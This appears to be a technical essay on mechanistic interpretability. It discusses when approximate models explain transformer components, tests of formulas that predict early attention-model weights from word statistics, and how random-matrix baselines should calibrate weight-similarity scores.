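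They illustrate the danger with linear models, which give each input feature a single weight. Someone who hears that an animal has six legs and four wings takes it for a bee. If they then learn that it has three wings, they will probably still think it is a bee that has lost a wing, but if they learn that it has two, they may decide it is a fly. A single weight for "number of wings" cannot express this, because it gives the loss of each wing the same effect. Similarly, lowering an attention score by one can move a large share of the attention or almost none.

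Mittelstadt and colleagues also borrow the philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between properties of a model that are known to match its target, properties that are known not to, and properties for which this is unknown. For example, a Python program might predict a head's attention pattern using the condition "the previous word is a verb". Until somebody tests it, we don't know whether that condition corresponds to anything inside the head. Readers are most likely to go wrong about properties of this third kind, because a readable program makes all its properties look equally well supported.

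*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) is much more favourable to approximate models. On the traditional view, an explanation has to be true, because otherwise Ptolemy's astronomy would count as one. Páez thinks that explanations of opaque networks can't meet this condition, and proposes aiming instead for understanding, which is compatible with some falsehood. On this view, approximate models are the best way to understand a network as a whole. Philosophers disagree about how much falsehood is compatible with understanding. Moderates still require the central claims to be true, while Elgin drops that requirement altogether.

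Páez supports this partly by arguing that randomness in training keeps people from tracing a network's decision to causal paths in the hidden layers. That seems too pessimistic for transformers. After training, the same input gives the same probabilities, and researchers can overwrite any internal value and see how the output changes. They can therefore often find out whether a central claim about the mechanism is true, so they have less reason not to check.

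Sullivan proposes examining each method's distortions to determine whether they belong to a successful idealisation or deceive the user. Leading methods that score the importance of input features fail this test, as do counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed a decision. This result counts against both critics and defenders, because idealisation is legitimate in principle but popular tools have not met the standard for it.

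### Finding the algorithm or predicting the behaviour

People also want different things from an explanation. Realists want to find the algorithm the network actually runs, while pragmatists want to predict and control its behaviour, and care about the algorithm only as far as it helps them do so.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the realist aim precisely. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the network's activations on a given distribution of data. They also require that a mechanistic explanation refer to real entities in the network, trace a continuous causal chain from cause to behaviour, and yield testable predictions. All this assumes that people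 can understand the algorithms that networks learn. They call that assumption a conjecture, and concede that the project is intractable without it.

The word "closely" means that even this realism allows approximation. The definition of explanatory faithfulness is weaker than it looks, because a match between values doesn't establish what the network does with them. A network might compute a value that nothing later depends on, and an explanation that reproduced this value perfectly could still be wrong to include it as a cause of the result. The separate requirement of a causal chain has to exclude such cases, and testing that requirement takes interventions.

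Several explanations may survive these tests. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between them by their explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is the probability $P(x_T \mid E)$ that the explanation $E$ gives to the data it was fitted to, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to new data. Co-explanation measures how well an explanation connects observations. Suppose an explanation gives a head a 0.5 probability of copying "Mary" and a 0.5 probability of copying "John", but says that the head copies either both names or neither. The probability that it copies both is then 0.5, instead of the 0.25 it would be if the two were independent, which is a gain of one bit.

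The virtues that should weigh most in the choice, in their view, are fruitfulness, simplicity and being hard to vary. For the last of these they define

$$hv(E) = \log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k$ measures complexity, and they call an explanation hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of $hv$. Suppose someone patches a program for an attention head with a special case for quotation marks. If the patch costs 30 bits and improves the fit by 12, $hv$ drops by 18 and the patch should go. The score guards against explanations that survive by collecting exceptions. It does depend on how one measures complexity, and different measures can rank the same explanations differently.

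Ayonrinde and Jaburi count practical usefulness, such as helping to remove knowledge from a model, as a form of fruitfulness. They treat it as evidence that an explanation is true, whereas a pragmatist treats it as the purpose of an explanation. Usefulness is fairly weak evidence of truth. Engineers can build good bridges using Newtonian physics even though it is inexact, and a feature can help to detect toxic text merely because it correlates with toxicity.

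Different errors also matter for the two aims. An explanation that has $a+(b+c)$ where the network computes $(a+b)+c$ is just as good for someone who only needs predictions, but it gives the realist the wrong algorithm. A model of a head that omits layer normalisation may have all the right steps and still put 73 percent of the attention where the head puts 55 percent. A realist can accept that discrepancy as a detail to fill in later, but the model may be useless to someone who needs accurate probabilities.

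Control requires something in between. Anyone editing the intermediate sum to change a network's behaviour has to know whether it is $a+b$ or $b+c$, but can ignore how the network calculates everything else. The two sides also disagree about rare failures. The gas law fails at high pressure but is still a good account of the pattern it describes. If an explanation of a safety-relevant component fails on one prompt in ten thousand, a realist may likewise call this an exception, but someone using the explanation to monitor for dangerous outputs can't dismiss the failure if those outputs occur on the prompts where it fails.

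### Terms both sides could accept

The two sides could still agree on when an inexact model explains something. The model's author would have to state its purpose, because Potochnik's test can't be applied without one, and the inputs on which it is supposed to hold, as Mittelstadt and colleagues demand. The author would also have to measure the error on those inputs, using a quantity that matters for that purpose. For the head's table, this quantity might be how often the most strongly promoted token changes when layer normalisation is put back.

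A small error isn't enough for a simplified model to explain a behaviour, because the effects of two omissions may happen to cancel. There should also be a reason to think that what the model leaves out does not cause the behaviour. For layer normalisation, one can test this by fixing every $\sigma$ at its average, running the network again, and checking whether the head still behaves as the simplified model predicts. If the behaviour disappears, the variation in $\sigma$ was part of its cause, however small the simplified model's error was.

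Rudin could accept these terms and still reject most explanations of individual decisions. Such an explanation must be almost exact, and a low average error over many inputs can't establish that it is almost exact for the decision in question.

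## What does a close match between predicted and learned weights show?

Im and colleagues tested their formulas for early weight matrices by training a transformer and comparing its weights with the formulas. The formulas fit the trained weights very well, but deleting the well-predicted part of an attention matrix hardly changed the network's predictions.

### Three tables of word statistics

The transformer in the theory has attention layers with one head each, but no MLP layers, layer normalisation or learned embeddings. With a vocabulary of 3,000 words, each word enters as a list of 3,000 numbers, with a 1 in the word's place and 0 everywhere else. Each entry of a weight matrix therefore refers to a pair of words and can be read without multiplying by embeddings.

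Each layer has a query-key matrix $W$, a value matrix $V$ that determines what the layer writes to the stream, and a list of position weights, one for each distance between two words. After the last layer, an output matrix $U$ turns the stream into logits. The formulas for all these weights are built from three tables of word statistics.

The bigram mapping $B$ records which words directly follow which:

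$$B_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|\mathcal{V}|}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of the text made up of word $i$, $P(j \mid i)$ is how often word $j$ comes right after it, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The entry is positive if $j$ follows $i$ more often than it would if all words were equally likely. In TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, the row for "red" has high entries for "ball", "car" and "truck".

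The interchangeability mapping is $\Sigma = B^\top B$, so $\Sigma_{ij} = \sum_k B_{ki}B_{kj}$. This entry is large when $i$ and $j$ tend to follow the same words. "They" scores highly with "she" and "he". "Happy" scores highly with "sad" because the two fit the same places in a sentence, even though they are opposites.

The context mapping $\Phi$ covers longer distances:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} P(\text{word } k+1 \text{ is } i,\ \text{word } m \text{ is } j) - \mu_j$$

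Suppose we pick a random position in a text of length $T$, then a random word from those up to that position. The double sum is the probability that this word is $j$ and the word right after the position is $i$. Subtracting $\mu_j$ makes each column sum to zero. The row for "fish" has high entries for "pond" and "lake".

All these examples come from word counts in the stories, so they illustrate the tables rather than what the network learned. The paper selects them from each word's 30 highest entries.

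### From word counts to weights

Suppose all the weights start at zero. The value matrices then add nothing to the stream, so if the current word is $i$, the stream contains only the 1 in place $i$, and the logit for word $j$ is $U_{ij}$. Since every $U_{ij}$ is zero, the network gives every word the same probability, $1/|\mathcal{V}|$.

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the actual outcome, which is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for all others. Averaging over the training text gives

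$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial U_{ij}} = \frac{P(i)}{|\mathcal{V}|} - P(i)\,P(j \mid i) = -B_{ij}$$

Gradient descent moves each weight against its derivative, by an amount proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. After the first step, $U$ is therefore exactly $\eta B$.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has three words, and in the text "ball" follows "red" twice, "car" follows "red" once and "red" follows "ball" once. "Red" is the current word in three of the four cases. Its entry for "ball" is 2/4 − (3/4)/3 = 0.25, its entry for "car" is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and its entry for "red" is 0 − 1/4 = −0.25. The first step makes "ball" more likely after "red" and "red" less likely, and leaves the logit for "car" unchanged.

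No other weights can change at the first step. A layer's output affects the loss only through $U$, which was zero, so $V$ first changes at the second step. The attention pattern has no effect while that output is zero, so $W$ first changes at the third step. Until then, each head attends equally to all the words so far, which is why $\Phi$ gives them equal weight.

The main part of each matrix after $s$ steps, called its leading term, follows from repeating this calculation:

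| weights | leading term after $s$ steps | first nonzero at |
|---|---|---|
| output matrix $U$ | $s\eta\, B$ | step 1 |
| value matrix $V$ | $\binom{s}{2}\eta^2\, \Phi^\top B^\top$ | step 2 |
| query-key matrix $W$ | $\left(3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4\, Q$ | step 3 |
| position weights | $\left(3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4\, \Delta$ | step 3 |

The value matrix works together with the output matrix. If "pond" has already appeared in the story, $\Phi^\top$ links it to "fish", and $B^\top$ links "fish" to words that often come right before it, perhaps "big". The layer writes these words into the residual stream, and the output matrix raises the scores of the words that usually follow them, including "fish".

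To build $Q$, Im and colleagues take each position in the training text and score every earlier word by how strongly the product $\Sigma\Phi$ links it to the word that follows that position. They centre the scores, divide them by the number of words so far, and assign each score to the pair of the current word and the earlier word. Averaging over the text gives a $Q$ that makes the head attend to words that help predict the next one. They build $\Delta$ the same way, using distances instead of words.

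None of these expressions depends on the layer, so the theory predicts that all layers start out learning the same thing.

### How far the theorem reaches

Im and colleagues prove that the weights stay within a stated distance of their leading terms as long as

$$s\eta \le \min\left(\frac{5}{8\sqrt{T}},\ \frac{1}{12L}\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. Their main experiment trains a three-layer model on sequences of 200 words. The two limits are then 0.044 and 0.028, so $s\eta$ may not exceed 0.028. With a learning rate of 0.005, that is five steps.

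The experiment ran for much longer. With 65,536 text samples in batches of 2,048, one pass through the data (an epoch) takes 32 steps, so 100 epochs take 3,200. A second run used a learning rate of 0.05, at which the theorem doesn't cover even one step. The theorem also assumes that every step uses the whole dataset rather than a batch.

Even for the first five steps, the theorem's guarantee for the query-key matrix $W$ is very weak. After five steps, the coefficient of $Q$ is about $2.2 \times 10^{-8}$, while the error bound is $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, more than a thousand times as large. $Q$ is an average of products of word frequencies, so its length is far below 1,000, and $W$ could satisfy the bound while pointing in any direction.

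The proof also covers random starting weights, but for this experiment their standard deviation could be at most about $2 \times 10^{-13}$. Ordinary transformers start with random weights many orders of magnitude larger, and the predicted part has to outgrow them before it can dominate a matrix.

So almost all the evidence for the formulas comes from measurements of particular training runs. That doesn't make it weak, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

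### The measured match

At the small learning rate, the cosine similarity between the learned weights and their leading terms never fell below 0.9995 for the query-key matrices, 0.9992 for the value matrices and 0.9985 for the output matrix. A similar run with 10,000 word fragments instead of 3,000 whole words gave minimums between 0.9979 and 0.9999 over ten epochs. At the large learning rate, all the cosines were at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had dropped from 8.00 to 5.35.

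These numbers are much too high to be chance, since a random matrix of this size would have a cosine of around 0.0003. But the small-rate run is a weaker test than 3,200 steps would normally be, because $s\eta$ is only 16 at the end. If a word makes up 5 percent of the text and another word follows it a tenth of the time, the formula gives a corresponding logit of about 16 × 0.005 = 0.08, which raises the odds of the second word by only 8 percent. If that is typical, the network's predictions were still close to random guesses when the run ended. Im and colleagues don't report the loss for this run.

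When steps are small, the point that gradient descent reaches depends mainly on the product $s\eta$, so a hundred epochs at the small rate take the network roughly as far as ten at the large one. The near-perfect cosines probably come from the first tenth of the same path, before the cosines fall to 0.7.

The large-rate run is more informative because the network had learned something by the end. Its loss fell from 8.00, equivalent to choosing among 3,000 equally likely words, to 5.35, equivalent to choosing among about 210. The model was still far from able to write a story. By then the cosines had dropped to about 0.7, which means the formulas omitted about as much of a matrix as they included.

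Common words also dominate these scores, because every entry in row $i$ of $B$ contains the factor $P(i)$, the frequency of word $i$. If one word is 500 times as frequent as another and their successors are equally predictable, the more common word's row contributes 250,000 times as much to the squared length of $B$. The cosine for the output matrix could therefore stay high even if the rows for most rare words were wrong.

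Cosines also don't test the size of each matrix, which the leading terms specify at every step. Comparing the predicted sizes with the actual ones would be a stricter test. For instance, the output matrix can't keep growing in proportion to $s$, because its gradient shrinks as the model's predictions improve.

### An indirect comparison in Pythia

Im and colleagues also examined Pythia-1.4B, an open language model from 2023 whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. It has learned embeddings and 24 layers, each with an MLP and several attention heads, so the entries of its matrices don't correspond directly to pairs of words.

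To get around this, they ran the model on each vocabulary token separately and recorded the vectors that entered and left each layer. For attention, they averaged the query-key matrices of a layer's heads and multiplied the average on both sides by the recorded input vectors to get a token-by-token table. They then computed the table's covariance matrix, whose entries measure how similarly two tokens behave in the table, and took its cosine similarity with the covariance matrix of $Q$. For the value matrices, they compared the covariance of the layer's output vectors with that of $\Phi^\top B^\top$.

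Covariances are useful here because they don't depend on the coordinates a network uses. The same tokens can be similar in two sets of vectors that have different lengths and axes. But covariances discard information that matters for attention. Reversing every sign in a table leaves its covariance unchanged, so a layer that attended least to the tokens $Q$ ranks highest would still get a perfect score.

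Early in training, the output vectors agreed strongly with the theory in every layer, and so did the attention tables in every layer except the first. Later the match weakened, starting with the earlier layers. Results were very similar when the word statistics came from a different collection of web text. Leaving out each layer's MLP output also made little difference, except in the first layer. Im and colleagues suggest that MLPs may at first work much like the predicted value matrix.

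Neighbouring layers are bound to look alike because each layer's output vector still contains everything earlier layers have added, so the agreement across 24 layers is less impressive than it sounds. The results for individual heads are more revealing. In layer 13, the heads began to differ from one another sooner than in layers 2 and 24, although the theory gives them all the same target.

The comparison covers steps 1 to 512 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, which is less than half a percent, and the match was already fading within that range. Still, any match is notable because Pythia's developers used the Adam optimiser, which rescales the steps for each weight separately, whereas the theory assumes plain gradient descent.

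How notable a close match is depends on the score random matrices would get. That score need not be near zero, because the cosine between two covariance matrices is never negative. Im and colleagues report no random-matrix baseline in either the January 2026 preprint or the version published at ICLR.

### Deleting the predicted part

If the leading terms are most of what the network has learned, removing them should hurt its predictions. Im and colleagues tested this on the three-layer model trained at the large learning rate. From one matrix $M$ at a time, they removed its projection onto the leading term $M^*$:

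$$M' = M - \frac{\langle M, M^*\rangle}{\langle M^*, M^*\rangle}\, M^*$$

The angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. The remainder has a cosine of zero with the prediction. Since all the cosines were above 0.7, each deletion removed roughly half of the matrix's squared length or more.

The last column of this table gives the damage as a share of the improvement from training, which lowered the loss from 8.006 (the loss of a uniform guess among 3,000 words) to 5.349.

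| matrix with its predicted part deleted | loss | share of the improvement lost |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.349 | – |
| query-key, first layer | 5.350 | 0.04% |
| query-key, second layer | 5.352 | 0.1% |
| query-key, third layer | 5.361 | 0.5% |
| value, first layer | 6.192 | 32% |
| value, second layer | 6.526 | 44% |
| value, third layer | 6.520 | 44% |
| output | 8.287 | 111% |

The theory predicts the directions of the query-key matrices about as well as those of the other weight matrices. But deleting the predicted part of a query-key matrix barely affects the loss, while deleting the predicted part of the output matrix makes the network worse than a uniform guess.

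Im and colleagues regard this ranking as a success for the theory, because the leading terms of the output, value and query-key matrices are proportional to $\eta$, $\eta^2$ and $\eta^4$ respectively. This is a good argument for the first few steps, when $s\eta$ is small and its higher powers are much smaller. By the end of this run, however, $s\eta$ is 160, so its higher powers are larger than its lower ones. The ranking may still hold for the reason they give, but confirming this would require measuring the sizes of the matrices.

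The shares in the last column add up to well over 100 percent, so they don't divide the total effect among the matrices. Deleting part of one matrix also disrupts others that had adjusted to it. This probably explains how the model can do worse than guessing when the leading term is deleted from the output matrix. The remaining terms are corrections to the leading term, and without it they push the logits in the wrong direction.

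### Why similar weights can matter so little

The query-key matrices may matter so little because their entries are small. Suppose $W$ gives two words scores of 0.02 and 0.01. The softmax then assigns them 50.2 and 49.8 percent of the attention, and deleting $W$ would change this to 50 percent each. If every entry of $W$ were 300 times as large, the scores would be 6 and 3, and the shares would be 95 and 5 percent. The cosine with $Q$ is the same in both cases. After 100 epochs, the heads may still be taking something close to a plain average of the words so far, which would explain why the value matrices matter more than the query-key matrices.

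There are other explanations. The theory gives all three layers the same leading term, so when one layer loses it, the other two may compensate. In that case, deleting the term from all three at once would cause much more damage than the separate deletions suggest. Or the attention that matters may come from the part of $W$ that the theory doesn't predict. Deleting each matrix completely would test this. Im and colleagues report neither experiment, so their results show that the predicted part of any single query-key matrix is dispensable, but not why.

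Conversely, a matrix can move away from the formula without losing the association it describes. Bietti and colleagues give the ideal weights for predicting each word from the one before it as the log probabilities $\log P(j \mid i)$, which, unlike $B$, don't contain the frequency $P(i)$. Training a network to predict bigrams perfectly would therefore have to remove the frequency factor that the first steps put in.

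Suppose one word is 100 times as common as another, and the same words follow each in the same proportions. The common word's row is 100 times as long as the other word's row in $B$, but the two rows are equally long in the ideal solution. Even if the two solutions differed only in these row lengths, the cosine between them would be just 0.71, although both would rank the possible next words in the same order.

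A test of function would detect this. For matrices that should link particular inputs to particular outputs, Bietti and colleagues measure how often the correct output gets the highest score. In the example, this measure is the same for both solutions. A cosine of 0.7 may therefore mean that half of what the formula describes is missing, or that the network has all the associations and only their relative strengths differ.

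### The start of training and the finished model

The experiments support the claim that when small attention-only models start with weights near zero and learn by gradient descent, the weights initially follow simple word statistics. The output matrix learns first, then the value matrices, then attention. Bietti and colleagues found a similar order in a two-layer transformer with frozen random embeddings, trained on artificial text. When they trained only the query-key matrices at first, these learned nothing, because attention had no useful signal to learn from until the output associations existed.

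A claim about the finished model would need different evidence. Im and colleagues write that the early features change the text output only slightly. They expect links such as the one between "fish" and "pond" to anchor later learning, which is plausible, but they don't test it. One test would be to suppress a link early in training and check whether later learning suffers.

The artificial text of Bietti and colleagues shows what the early formulas can miss. Most of its characters follow fixed bigram statistics taken from Shakespeare. In each sequence, however, a few characters each have a single fixed successor, which is chosen anew for every sequence. Word counts over the whole dataset don't help predict these successors, so the network has to look back at what followed the character when it last appeared in the sequence. A full two-layer transformer predicted them with over 99 percent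 accuracy, compared with about 55 percent for a single layer.

The two-layer model does this with an induction head. A head in the first layer attends to the previous character and copies it to the current position. A head in the second layer attends to a position whose previous character matches the current one, and predicts the character there. The two heads need different weights, so formulas that give every layer the same weights can't describe them.

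Induction heads developed later than the global bigram statistics. Late in training, some matrices moved away from the values Bietti and colleagues had predicted, and the probe results for those matrices got slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the layer storing the bigrams had begun to use the induction head's output to make better predictions. If so, the network departed from the simplified model because it was still learning.

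## How well would a random matrix built from the same embeddings do?

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what score an unrelated matrix would get. For the raw weights of the three-layer model that Im and colleagues trained, that score is zero, give or take about 0.0003. But many comparisons involve matrices that share some structure, such as tables computed from embeddings. Two such matrices can have a cosine of 0.5 or even 0.9 even when neither provides any information about the other.

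### Why unrelated matrices can score high

The calculations for random matrices below are the author's own. They assume Gaussian (normally distributed) random numbers, so real weights will deviate from them.

Suppose each of $V$ tokens has a random vector of $d$ numbers. Stacked on top of one another, the vectors form a $V$ by $d$ matrix $A$, and $AA^\top$ is a table of the overlaps between all pairs of tokens. A diagonal entry compares a token with itself, so it is a sum of $d$ squares and comes to about $d$. In the other entries, positive and negative products mostly cancel, which leaves about $\sqrt{d}$ with a random sign. A second table $BB^\top$, made from unrelated vectors, has nearly the same diagonal and completely different entries everywhere else. The cosine between the two tables is therefore the diagonal's share of the squared length:

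$$\cos \approx \frac{V d^2}{V d^2 + V^2 d} = \frac{d}{V+d}$$

With 50,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, roughly the sizes in the covariance comparison for Pythia-1.4B, this is 0.04. If $d$ equals $V$, it is 0.5.

An offset shared by all the rows of each matrix raises the score much further. Suppose we add one vector to every row of $A$ and an unrelated vector to every row of $B$, each with a tenth of the squared length of a row's random part. Every entry of both tables then goes up by $0.1d$, or about 205, while the random entries off the diagonal are typically around 50. This large common constant raises the cosine between the tables from 0.04 to about 0.94.

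Subtracting the average row from each matrix first (centring) brings it back to 0.04. A table called a covariance matrix may not have been centred this way. A standard routine that treats the tokens as variables subtracts each token's own average over its 2,048 numbers, which leaves most of the offset in place.

Uneven row lengths also raise the cosine. In natural text, the second most common word is very roughly half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. If the rows of $A$ and $B$ are otherwise random but have lengths proportional to these frequencies, a few common words dominate both tables and the cosine exceeds 0.99. Im and colleagues scaled the rows of their formulas to equal length before the Pythia comparison, which removes the uneven lengths from one side of the comparison.

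Suppose two token-by-token tables, $E W_1 E^\top$ and $E W_2 E^\top$, share trained embeddings $E$ and differ only in their random $d$ by $d$ cores, $W_1$ and $W_2$. As before, we multiply each table by its own transpose and compare the results. Because the embeddings are shared, the calculation runs over $d$ dimensions instead of $V$ tokens. If no small group of directions dominates the embeddings, the cosine is about $d/(d+d)$, or 0.5, compared with 0.04 without shared embeddings.

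The score also depends on the core's rank, the number of independent directions it uses. A single attention head's matrix has a rank of perhaps 128, and random cores of that rank would score only about 0.06.

### The same effect in published comparisons

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines the effect of high floors on comparisons between whole networks. The hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is that networks represent the world more and more alike as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. One measure used to support it, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), is the cosine between two centred overlap tables that have one row per input instead of one per token.

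The paper proves that the score of unrelated representations grows in proportion to $d/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. The comparisons it replicated used 1,024 image-text pairs, with $d/n$ as high as 8. At that ratio, the formula above gives pure noise a score of 0.89.

Wider networks therefore look more alike even if they have nothing in common. CKA's correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance similarity. Another measure is the fraction of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. For unrelated networks it averages $k/(n-1)$, or 10/1,023, whatever their width. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction, so some of the reported convergence is real, but it concerns which inputs are close together much more than how far apart they are.

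### Choosing what to keep

A good null baseline keeps everything about the trained component except the proposed mechanism. Researchers can keep more or less of the component, and each choice rules out a different explanation of a high score.

| null baseline | what it keeps | what a score well above it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | the matrix's shape | that any matrices of this shape would match |
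| noise with matched mean and variance | the average entry and the spread | that a common offset produces the match |
| matched covariance or spectrum | how unevenly the matrix stretches different directions | that low rank or a few dominant directions produce it |
| trained embeddings around a random core | the similarities between token embeddings | that the embeddings alone produce it |
| shuffled token labels | every number in the trained matrix | that the match has nothing to do with which token is which |
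| word frequency alone | how common each word is | that common words produce it |
| a different trained head | whatever training does to heads in general | that the account would fit any head |

In the second baseline, the cosine depends only on the size of the mean relative to the standard deviation. If the mean is half the standard deviation, two unrelated matrices have a cosine of 0.2.

The third baseline can be built by splitting the trained matrix into two rotations and a list of stretching factors, its singular values, and replacing the rotations with random ones. The result has the same rank and strength as the trained matrix but acts along random directions.

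Matching the spectrum is worthwhile because trained weights differ from Gaussian noise in many ways unrelated to any proposed mechanism. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) measured the overlap between the 64-dimensional subspaces that GPT-2 small's heads read from and write to. Their score is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. For random subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream, it averages $64^2/768$, or 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The scores of trained heads fitted this distribution poorly, particularly in their spread, even for the pairing of weights that came closest to it. A pair of heads can therefore differ from random subspaces for reasons unrelated to the heads working together. Yamagiwa and colleagues advise caution about significance tests against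 this distribution and would prefer a baseline built from the observed weights.

Shuffling the token labels uses the observed weights, but it can be too lenient a test. It may give the row for "the" to a word that occurs once in a million. If a formula fits only because it and the trained matrix both have long rows for common words, shuffling destroys that match too, and the formula looks better than it should. Researchers can avoid this by shuffling only among words of similar frequency. Gröger and colleagues make the same point about grouped inputs, where a valid shuffle must preserve the groups.

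The frequency-only baseline shows how much of the fit is possible without information about word pairs. For the bigram mapping $B$, it replaces the probability that $j$ follows $i$ with the overall share of $j$ among next words, so every word has the same next-word probabilities. In the three-word text about "red", "ball" and "car" used earlier to calculate the first training step, the resulting matrix has a cosine of 0.63 with $B$. That text is too small to indicate the cosine for TinyStories, but the cosine is easy to compute for any corpus.

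If the claim is about one specific head, the most demanding baseline is a different trained head. The Python programs that Hayes and colleagues fitted to GPT-2's heads mostly failed this comparison, since another head's program usually matched a head better than its own did. But heads can share a function, and a good account of one will then also fit the others. An account that fails is therefore not specific to its head, but it may still be correct.

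### Random matrices as relation heads

Elhelo and Geva infer heads' functions from their weights, and they tested this method against random matrices combined with trained embeddings. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15 percent on the word pairs. This threshold is low, and they worried that a matrix could reach it just because the paired words have similar embeddings. "Big" and "bigger", for instance, probably have similar embeddings, so a matrix that did little more than pass its input through could appear to map words to their comparatives.

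For each layer, the comparison used as many random matrices as the layer has heads. Their entries were Gaussian, with the mean and standard deviation of that layer's output-value matrices. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices counted as relation heads, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. In the other five models (Phi-2, two sizes of Pythia and two of Llama-3.1), no random matrix did.

This is good evidence that the embeddings alone don't produce the result. If all 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL had been random, about 5 would have passed, so perhaps 2 percent of the 250 heads that did pass are false positives. The random matrices were tested against as many relations as the trained heads, so the comparison accounts for chance matches.

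The random baseline could still be stricter. The random matrices use all 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL's residual stream, while a trained head's matrix has a rank of only 64. Random matrices with the same singular values as the trained ones might pass more often, because they concentrate their output in fewer directions. Some relations are also easier to match by chance. A matrix that promoted "they" after every word would give the correct pronoun for many plural nouns, so it might pass for noun to pronoun. Elhelo and Geva don't say which relations the five random matrices matched.

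The ablations used other trained heads as the baseline. Pythia 12B named the right capital for 97 percent of countries. Removing the heads with the highest scores for this relation reduced its accuracy to zero, but removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads left it at 95 percent. The random matrices show that high scores are rare without training, and the ablation shows that the model depends on the heads that have them.

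### Bigram predictions from random layers

Trained embeddings made much more difference in Chang and Bergen (2025), *Bigram Subnetworks*. A bigram subnetwork is a subset of a language model's weights that predicts the next token from the current one alone when all other weights are set to zero. Chang and Bergen find one by freezing the weights and using gradient descent to choose which to keep. They search all the weights except those in the embeddings, unembeddings and layer normalisation.

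Chang and Bergen measure success by surprisal, the cross-entropy loss on a single token. If a subnetwork's surprisals have a correlation of 1 with those computed from bigram frequencies, the same tokens have high surprisal under both. Chang and Bergen also ran the search on random networks, with and without trained embeddings. The table gives the correlations for two Pythia models and a retrained copy of GPT-2 small.

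| what makes the predictions | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole trained network | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| subnetwork of the trained network | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| subnetwork of a fully random network | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| subnetwork of random layers, with trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| trained embeddings with no layers between them | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
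| trained embeddings joined by a fitted linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

In Pythia 1B, the trained network beats a fully random one by 0.091, but it beats random layers with trained embeddings by only 0.001. In Pythia 160M, random layers with trained embeddings do slightly better than the trained network. Finding a bigram subnetwork in the trained layers is therefore no evidence that those layers learned bigrams. Chang and Bergen conclude that the trained embeddings are much of the reason the search succeeds.

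The search is also very flexible. In Pythia 1B it decides separately whether to keep each of 805 million weights, and nothing in these runs discouraged it from keeping too many. With so many random weights to choose from, it can build a connection between the input and output embeddings without any training of those weights. The embeddings alone do badly, so the search does need the random weights. A baseline with the same freedom to fit becomes more important as a method becomes more flexible.

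Chang and Bergen have better evidence that the subnetworks matter. When they added a reward for keeping few weights, their search found a subnetwork of Pythia 1B that kept only 0.17 percent of the weights and reached a correlation of 0.959. Removing those weights from the trained model severely damaged its predictions, while removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. They also searched for a small subnetwork that imitates the whole model, and it shared 15.3 times as many weights with the bigram subnetwork as expected by chance.

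These results concern particular weights in the trained network, so the success of random layers doesn't undermine them. A search for a sparse subnetwork in random layers with trained embeddings would be a useful addition. If it also reached about 0.96 with 0.17 percent of the weights, we couldn't infer anything about training from the small size of the trained network's subnetwork either.

### The best score to expect

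Even a correct simplified model may not get a perfect score. Networks start from random weights and usually see their training data in random order, so two training runs produce somewhat different networks. A formula based on word statistics cannot predict these differences. To estimate the highest achievable score, one can train the same architecture several times with different random seeds and compare the resulting networks with each other, using the same measure as for the simplified model.

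Two runs of an ordinary transformer generally have different axes for the residual stream, so this comparison needs token-by-token tables rather than raw matrices. Raw matrices are enough for the architecture in Im and colleagues' theory because its axes are fixed.

The agreement between two runs is a little too low to use as a ceiling for a simplified model's score. Suppose 81 percent of each matrix's squared length is common to all runs and the rest is random. Two runs then have a cosine of 0.81 with each other. A simplified model that captured the common part perfectly would have a cosine of $\sqrt{0.81}$, or 0.90, with each run, because only the run contains a random part. A simplified model can therefore exceed the agreement between runs without being overfitted.

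Retraining a large model several times takes a lot of compute. Gröger and colleagues instead use the measure's highest possible value, usually 1, as the limit. This value is easy to obtain, but it can make any match look further from its limit than it is.

### Reporting the result

Suppose a simplified model has a similarity of 0.70 with a trained component. A researcher draws 200 random matrices from a suitable null baseline and gets scores between 0.57 and 0.67, averaging 0.62. Networks retrained from other seeds suggest a ceiling of 0.90.

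All 200 null scores belong in the report, preferably as a histogram, because an average can hide a few random matrices that do very well. The next step is to rank the real score among them. If $b$ of $m$ null scores are at least as high, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

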